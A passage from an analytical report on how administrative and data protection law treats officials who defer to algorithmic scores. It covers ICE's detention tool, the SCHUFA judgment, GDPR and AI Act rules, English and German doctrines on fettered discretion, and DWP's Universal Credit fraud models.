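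Agencies have two main replies. The act exempts rules of organization and procedure, such as which office handles a file. Agencies may also develop policy through their decisions on individual claims. Talbert notes that this practice is easiest to defend when officials have real discretion in each case.

Suppose the benefits office from the start of this report introduces a program that can't process a payment to anyone who has moved house twice in a year. No officer can then use the program to pay these people, whatever their files contain. The agency could hardly call this restriction procedural, since it determines who gets money, and no official has considered an individual case. Of the situations in this report, a court would be most likely to require notice and comment in this one.

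If the program only preselects "refuse" and an officer must type a reason to pay, the agency will argue that officers remain free to decide. A claimant would have to show that they aren't free in practice, perhaps because managers question every payment. An override rate near zero would help but wouldn't be enough on its own.

If officers get into the habit of refusing claims that the program flags, the agency has no rule to publish for comment, because no one in authority has adopted one. A claimant can still argue that the officer failed to consider the individual case. If managers began to correct officers who paid flagged claims, the habit would start to look like agency policy, even if it was unwritten. The law on public notice is therefore poorly suited to informal rulebooks, which usually begin as habits.

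ICE's 2017 change falls between the first two situations. It removed the option of release from the software's recommendations, but for the officers making the decisions, it worked as a default toward detention. ICE could point out that officers kept the power to release people. Critics could reply that officers almost never did so when the software recommended detention, and that releases halved when the software changed.

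### Talbert's proposal

The legal scholar Danielle Citron argued in 2008 that programmers can alter a policy when they translate it into code, and so make new rules without the public process that the law requires. Talbert extends this concern to software that shapes how officials reason. He proposes that a system may need formal rulemaking if it meets three conditions:

1. Officials must use it for decisions that affect benefits, liberty or other protected interests.
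2. Its design limits the lawful lines of reasoning open to them across cases.
3. That design becomes part of the official record that courts review.

He would exclude minor changes to screens, workflows or thresholds unless they restrict reasoning or materially change outcomes. For systems that meet all three conditions, he wants agencies to disclose the main design features and assess major changes under existing notice-and-comment rules.

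Talbert considers ICE's tool the stronger of his two examples because the agency removed an outcome from it. But officers could still choose release, so it's doubtful that the tool meets the second condition. It is even less likely to meet the third. Evans and Koulish report that ICE puts a printout of the assessment in its own file but doesn't give it to the detainee, the detainee's lawyer or the immigration judge who reviews the detention. If the third condition refers to the record that judges see, an agency could escape the test by keeping its tool secret. Dropping the condition would solve this problem, but the test would then cover many more systems, because Talbert relies on that condition as its main limit.

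If ICE had published its tool's scoring rules, an immigration lawyer could have spotted an error in them. The program treated deportation charges for violating a protection order as grounds for mandatory detention, although Congress had not listed them as grounds. Evans and Koulish think the mistake may have affected thousands of people. But Koulish and Evans counted 19 changes to the algorithm between 2012 and 2016, and a long public process for each would have delayed improvements too, including the decision to stop counting minor traffic offences.

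### The New York lawsuit

Detained migrants in New York challenged ICE's practice in court in 2020. Hellerstein's *Opinion & Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* summarises their claim that the local field office had followed an unannounced "No-Release Policy" since mid-2017. The office allegedly detained without bond virtually everyone it arrested, even people who were neither dangerous nor likely to flee. Koulish and Evans found that in 2013 the office detained without bond about 40% of people rated low risk for both danger and flight, and that by 2018 it detained all such people.

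The alleged policy began at about the same time as the software change, which complicates Hausman's national estimate. If managers in New York or elsewhere told staff to stop releasing people that June, some of the fall in releases came from those instructions rather than the tool. Hausman had also given evidence for the plaintiffs, and *Declaration of David Hausman* (2020) states that he was a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union until July 2019. This background is relevant, though his later article relies on a sudden change in ICE's own records.

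ICE replied that its officers exercised discretion in every case and that the plaintiffs had not identified a "final agency action", the kind of completed decision a court can review. The judge nevertheless ordered the office on 31 March 2020 to return to the individual assessments it had made before June 2017, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Velesaca v. Decker*. The plaintiffs could therefore challenge an unwritten practice by relying on the duty to consider each person, without first showing that ICE should have consulted the public about its software.

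The parties settled in 2022, but the plaintiffs' lawyers returned to court in March 2025. According to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE's 'No Release Policy' Is Back In Effect* (2025), they said that the office had released one person and offered bond to nobody between January 2024 and February 2025, a detention rate of 99.8%. That rate implies a total of roughly 500 people. Most of those months fell under the Biden administration, so if the figures are right, the practice did not depend on the administration that had removed the release recommendation. *Federal Judge Orders ICE to Follow the Law*, an announcement by the Bronx Defenders, one of the organisations that brought the case, reports that a judge then ordered ICE to comply. In May 2026 Talbert wrote that ICE was still expanding its use of algorithmic tools, though he did not say how officers were using this one.

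## When the law treats a followed score as a decision: the SCHUFA judgment

When critics attacked ICE's tool and the Home Office's visa ratings, both agencies replied that officers made the final decisions. SCHUFA, a German company that sells credit scores to banks, similarly argued in a dispute over a refused loan that it only supplied information and its customers made the decisions. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), whose interpretations of EU law bind national courts, rejected this argument in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment. It held that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision if somebody else relies on the score heavily enough.

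### A loan refused after a low score

SCHUFA groups people with others who share their characteristics and uses those others' past behaviour to estimate how likely each person is to repay a loan. A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the judgment, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and asked it to erase some entries she thought wrong. According to the legal scholar Nathan Genicot in Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), the company told her that her score was 85.96%. It described its method in broad terms but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. The data protection commissioner for the state of Hesse declined to order SCHUFA to do more. OQ appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether the score fell under Article 22 of the General Data Protection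 Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data.

Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The CJEU split this into three conditions. First, there must be a decision, a word the Court read broadly enough to include the result of a calculation. Second, the decision must be solely automated, and the score met this condition because a program had produced it. Third, the decision must have a serious effect, and for this the CJEU relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that an insufficient score leads a bank to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". Because lenders draw "strongly" on the score, it plays "a determining role" in whether people get credit.

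The Court applied the words "solely automated" to the score, not to the refusal. Even if a bank employee had read OQ's application before turning it down, the program had already produced the score. Involving a person at the last stage therefore doesn't necessarily take a score outside Article 22.

The finding in SCHUFA describes deference to the score, or a software constraint if a bank's own system rejects low scores automatically, and the CJEU didn't need to know which. Its reasoning would not cover a criterion that staff had learned from past scores. If a loan officer who had seen thousands of scores began to turn away people who resembled the low scorers, without asking for their scores, Article 22 would not apply because no program would have evaluated those people.

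The judgment does not ban scoring either. The CJEU described Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody complains. But the article makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. A public body would normally need a law that authorises the decision. The GDPR's preamble mentions monitoring fraud and tax evasion as a possible purpose of such a law. The law must at least let people obtain human intervention, give their side and challenge the result. The Wiesbaden court doubted that the German statute on credit scoring met the requirements, because the statute regulated how scores are used and not how they are calculated. The law firm Michalsons notes that the CJEU left that court to decide the question.

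### An explanation that nobody could give

The CJEU also argued that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, OQ would have a gap in her protection and Article 22 would be easy to get around. SCHUFA would say that it had decided nothing and so did not have to explain how it had reached her score, and the bank could not explain the score because it had never seen the formula.

Public agencies that build their own tools don't create quite the same gap. The Dutch benefits agency, for example, held both the formula and the power to decide. The argument from the gap is therefore weaker for such agencies than for SCHUFA. The argument from the score's determining role applies equally to them and seems sufficient on its own, but the CJEU was answering a question about three separate parties.

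In February 2025 the CJEU explained what people can demand when a score counts as an automated decision. In case C-203/22, a mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her finances as inadequate. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the agency had actually applied to her data. A complicated formula or a description of every step in the calculation would not be enough. The agency could instead tell her how much the result would have changed with different data. If it believed that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it had to give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which would weigh the agency's interests against hers.

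This is more useful than what SCHUFA told OQ, but part of the gap remains. An agency might tell someone in her position that her score would have been 92% without two old debts. She would still need to find out whether the bank lends at 92%, and the agency may not know. And because the duty to explain covers what the program did with her data, the explanation would not reveal an unwritten habit among loan officers of distrusting any score below 95%.

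### How strong is "strongly"?

The CJEU did not say how often lenders must follow a score for the score itself to count as a decision. Refusing "almost all" low scorers is clearly enough, and a score that a lender looks at but ignores clearly doesn't count. Of the cases in earlier sections, the Polish counsellors clearly meet the test, since they left more than 99% of profiles unchanged in the early figures. Croydon's officers clearly don't, since they refused only about half of the visa applications rated red. The judgment doesn't settle the case of the Dutch reviewers, who cut about four in five of the benefit claims they investigated.

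It also matters which cases a court counts. Suppose 1,000 people apply to a bank and 100 of them have low scores. The bank refuses 97 of the 100, and it also refuses 300 of the other 900 because they earn too little. Its decisions match the score in only 697 cases, or about 70%, even though it refuses 97% of applicants with low scores. The CJEU looked at what happens to applicants with low scores, which is the right group for someone in OQ's position.

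But even 97 refusals out of 100 show only that the decisions agreed with the score, not that the score influenced them. Researchers in child protection could measure influence by withholding scores, whereas the CJEU took the Wiesbaden court's finding as given. A lender or agency in a later case will probably argue that its staff reached the same result independently, and a court will have to decide who must prove it.

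It is also unclear whether reliance should be judged case by case. The finding about "almost all cases" described banks in general, not how OQ's lender had handled her application. Yet the ruling applies where the party that receives the score draws strongly on it, which suggests that the particular lender's conduct matters. Genicot observes that the same score could then count as a decision when one bank buys it but only as information when another does. SCHUFA would have to know in advance how each customer would use the score, because some duties to inform people arise before it processes their data. He suggests treating every credit score as a decision, and points to an American law that requires agencies to disclose scores regardless of how they are later used.

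That would work for credit agencies but would be harder to apply to public bodies, which use scores for everything from refusing a benefit to deciding where to put a help desk. Judging an office by its general practice seems a better compromise. A claimant can hardly prove what one official considered in four minutes, but the office can count how often a flag led to a refusal. The office could then try to show that the official in this case had really looked at the file.

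### The rules in December 2026

Article 22 itself has not yet changed, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed to rewrite it as a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. Under the proposal, a company could have relied on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision instead. The first draft from the Council, which represents the member states, struck this out, according to *Datenschutz-Reform*, a February 2026 article on the German news site Netzpolitik. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, welcomed the removal. The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026, and the summary in Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) lists many changes to the GDPR but none to Article 22. Talks with the European Parliament will begin only when its members have agreed their own position, according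 to the Brussels Times article *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*.

The EU's AI Act instead regulates human oversight of the system. Providers of high-risk systems, which include those that assess eligibility for public benefits, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to disregard or reverse an output and to stay aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name. Organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These requirements do not address what staff may have learned from earlier outputs.

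These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. By April, the Council and Parliament both wanted to postpone them until 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products (Mondaq, *Digital Omnibus On AI*). The compromise text kept those dates (Digital Watch, *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes*), and the EU adopted the AI amendments on 29 June (Society for Computers & Law, *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*). An agency that uses a model to assess benefit claims therefore has another year before the oversight duty applies.

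Britain has moved away from the EU's approach. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the British version of Article 22 from February 2026. Organisations may now make most significant decisions automatically if they tell people about the decisions, let them comment and challenge the result, and provide human intervention. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. The Act treats a decision as solely automated if it involves "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone judging this must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling. Ministers can specify by regulation which kinds of case count as having such involvement.

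The British wording seems to settle a point SCHUFA left open, because it refers to involvement in "the decision", which suggests that involvement is judged separately for each decision. An officer could be meaningfully involved in a file that took half an hour but not in the next, which took three minutes. Evidence of an office's general practice would still help to show what probably happened in a particular case. British courts may take SCHUFA into account but are not bound by it. They have yet to work out how much reading, time or authority makes a person's involvement meaningful.

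### Two older doctrines about official habits

Long before these statutes, courts dealt with officials who decided every case the same way. The leading English authority is *British Oxygen*, which the House of Lords, then the highest court, decided in 1970. The Board of Trade could pay grants towards new industrial equipment but had a policy of paying nothing for items that cost less than £25 each. British Oxygen had spent more than £4 million on gas cylinders that cost about £20 each, and the Board refused it a grant.

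The company lost. Lord Reid accepted that a ministry with many similar applications would develop a policy so precise that it could be called a rule. He saw nothing wrong with this as long as the authority was "always willing to listen to anyone with something new to say". The decision of an authority that refuses to listen is unlawful because the authority has fettered its discretion, meaning that it has given up a choice that Parliament told it to make.

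This doctrine fits informal rulebooks better than data protection law does, because it applies whether or not an algorithm produced an output, and the rule need not be written down. It covers staff who apply a criterion they have learned as well as staff who defer to an output. Its weakness is that people can say something new only if they know the rule. The claimant from the start of this report, whom the officer distrusted for moving house twice, could have explained that her first landlord sold the building. But the refusal letter mentioned only a missing receipt, so she would send the receipt without explaining the moves.

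English law partly addresses hidden rules. In *Lumba* (2011), the UK Supreme Court held that the Home Office had unlawfully detained foreign prisoners who had finished their sentences. Its published policy presumed that they would be released while it arranged their deportation, but officials were following an unpublished policy of detaining almost everyone. Documents showed that senior officials knew about the unpublished policy, whereas a rule that a few caseworkers have learned from an algorithm's past outputs may not be written down anywhere.

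Under the German principle of *Selbstbindung der Verwaltung* (self-binding of the administration), an authority that has consistently used its discretion in one way must decide similar cases the same way unless it has an objective reason not to. The principle rests on the constitutional guarantee of equality before the law. When an authority has guidelines, courts look at how officials have applied them in practice, so a practice can bind the authority even where it differs from the text. The authority may change its practice for future cases, and nobody can demand that an unlawful practice be applied to them.

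The two doctrines can lead to opposite results for the same habit. Suppose a benefits office has paid 300 claims in a row, each missing one receipt, and an officer refuses the next such claim because the program flagged it. A German claimant could argue that the office had bound itself to overlook one missing receipt, and ask what objective reason justified treating her differently. The flag alone would be a poor reason if the officer couldn't explain it. In England, the officer could reply that the law required an individual decision and that this was one. The Supreme Court held in 2018 that equal treatment is not a separate ground for overturning an official decision, although an unexplained difference in treatment may help to show that the decision was irrational.

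The conflict has limits, since German courts also overturn decisions by officials who didn't realise they had a choice, and English courts expect authorities to follow their published policies unless they have a good reason not to. A practice can govern ordinary cases and leave room for unusual ones. But an agency that discovers an informal rulebook can't simply tell staff to stop following it, because some claimants may be entitled to rely on a lawful habit that favours them. If the habit harms claimants, the agency has to find out which past refusals rested on it.

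### Whether human oversight makes bad tools acceptable

All these rules give great weight to the person who reviews an algorithm's output. Green (2022) argues in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that this is a mistake. He collected 41 laws, proposals, guidance documents and manuals on human oversight of public sector algorithms. Some restrict decisions made solely by machine, some stress that staff keep their discretion, and the most demanding require meaningful human input.

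Green found that the evidence didn't support any of the three approaches. In most studies, people could not reliably judge when an algorithm was wrong. He therefore also argued that allowing a tool to be used only if a person checks it makes a faulty tool look safe. Governments then adopt systems without having to defend them, and when something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame a junior official who had little chance of preventing it.

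He still wants people involved. Under his alternative, "institutional oversight", an agency must first justify in writing why an algorithm is suitable for the decision and produce evidence that the proposed human review works. It may use the algorithm only after the public has been able to examine this justification and a democratic body has approved it.

His reading of the evidence may have been too pessimistic. Allegheny County's hotline staff often reached sensible decisions even when the scores were wrong, and in the Colorado trial children did better when staff saw a score, although the staff seldom did what it implied. These findings weaken the general claim that people can't oversee algorithms, but evidence about each tool is still needed because a form of review that works in one office may fail in another.

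Another reply is that reviewers are useful even if they are poor at spotting an algorithm's errors, because they can hear explanations that no database contains and can be held accountable for a decision. These are good reasons to keep reviewers, but they don't answer Green's complaint, which was about counting reviewers' presence as proof that the algorithm is safe.

His proposal also faces practical objections. It could delay improvements, as could public notice for every change to ICE's tool. Institutional reviewers can be inattentive too, and a committee that approves every justification it receives would only repeat the officials' rubber-stamping at a higher level. Green's plan still has an advantage, because outsiders can check a published justification but not what an official does in four minutes with a file.

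The SCHUFA judgment closes part of the loophole that Green describes. An organisation can no longer be sure of avoiding Article 22 by having a person make the final decision after the score. But someone still has to suspect that the score was decisive, bring a case and find the figures to show it.

### "Always" a member of staff: the British benefits trial

In November 2026 the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), the British benefits ministry, was testing a machine learning model that helps choose which claims to review for Universal Credit, the main benefit for people on low incomes. According to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*, the department said that a member of staff would "always" make the decision on a selected claim, and that some of the model's criteria had to remain confidential.

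The reviews are already controversial. Polish Express' *Inwazyjne kontrole osób na zasiłkach i emerytów. Nowe uprawnienia DWP* reports the findings of the Administrative Fairness Lab, a British research group. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) carries out more than a million reviews a year, and only 21% find a payment error. Claimants have 14 days to produce evidence or risk losing their benefit, and many don't understand why they were chosen. *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration* (Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson, 2026) draws on interviews with 22 people who had been reviewed and questions whether the scheme can remain fair as it grows. The DWP describes the reviews as a way to find unreported changes, not as fraud investigations.

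On the SCHUFA approach, that 21% figure favours the department. If four in five reviewed claims are correct, selection clearly does not lead to a cut in "almost all cases". But the figure describes the programme as a whole, and the model is meant to raise it. If the model succeeded and 70% of its selections ended in a cut, that could mean it had found more errors or that reviewers had begun to trust it.

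The promise about staff also covers only the payment. Choosing the claim is a separate step that may have consequences, because the claimant then has two weeks to find old documents or risk losing an income. A claimant could argue that this choice is a significant decision made by a program. The department could answer that asking for evidence changes nobody's entitlement and that officials use the model only to set priorities. Whether that answer succeeds under the 2025 Act may depend on whether officials can, and sometimes do, remove claims from the list.

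An older DWP model is a good example of how to protect reviewers from the influence of a flag. It scores requests for advances, the loans people can get while they wait for their first Universal Credit payment. DWP's published record, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, states that staff see no risk rating and don't learn that the model referred a request, so they can't defer to it. The department also mixes in requests from a control group, which lets it compare staff decisions on the two groups. This is very close to the test that the Dutch agency never ran. The model's referrals turned out to be fraud risks about three times as often as requests from the control group.

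Staff can learn a criterion even when the flag is hidden. If older people make up a tenth of applicants but a third of referrals, reviewers may come to associate them with fraud. In *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, Trendall (2026) reports that the DWP's model was more likely to refer applicants aged 35 and over, although their referrals were less likely to prove correct. This suggests that reviewers had not come to associate older age with fraud. The model also referred people from abroad more often than British nationals, and reviewers rejected requests from both groups at the same rate. But the DWP counts a referral as correct when a reviewer rejects the request, so the comparison is reliable only if reviewers judge independently of the model. The DWP also trains the model on past outcomes, which could create a feedback loop.

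The department has published a lot about the advances model but withholds the number of requests the model referred. Over three years, staff rejected about 7,000 requests that the model had flagged, but nobody outside the department can tell whether these were most of the referred requests or a small minority. Without the total, a court could not begin to apply the SCHUFA test.

IBTimes UK does not report whether reviewers in the new trial will know that a model chose the claim. An auditor would need the following records to check whether staff really decide.

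| Record | What it would help to establish |
|---|---|
| The screens and referral notes that reviewers see | Whether staff know about the model's selection and could defer to it |
| The number of claims selected by the model, by other methods and at random, with the result of each review | How often selection leads to a cut, and whether similar claims fare better when staff don't know that a model chose them |
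| The reason for each cut, with late or incomplete replies counted separately | Whether reviewers found errors or only missing papers |
| Time spent on each review, daily targets, and the approvals needed to cut a payment or leave it alone | Whether staff have the time and authority to disagree |
| Decisions on one set of old files, made before the trial and again some months into it | Whether staff have learned a criterion |
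| Training notes, team messages and supervisors' corrections | Whether a criterion has become a shared office rule |
| A dated log of changes to the model and the case software | Whether the software has removed options from staff |
| Successful appeals, and whether they correct the training data | Whether mistaken cuts feed back into the model |

The department may resist publishing some of this. In its record on the advances model it withheld information from 17 fields, saying that disclosure could hamper the detection of crime. Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project, a legal charity, told Trendall that people can challenge such a refusal under freedom of information law but have no equivalent route for these transparency records. Showing the disputed material to an independent body, the CJEU's solution for trade secrets, would work here too. The department has already sent Parliament's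 Public Accounts Committee an assessment of how well the advances model works (DWP, *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions*, 2026). Most of the records in the table, such as the number of minutes staff spend on a review, would be of no use to a fraudster, although the log of changes to the model could reveal what it looks for.
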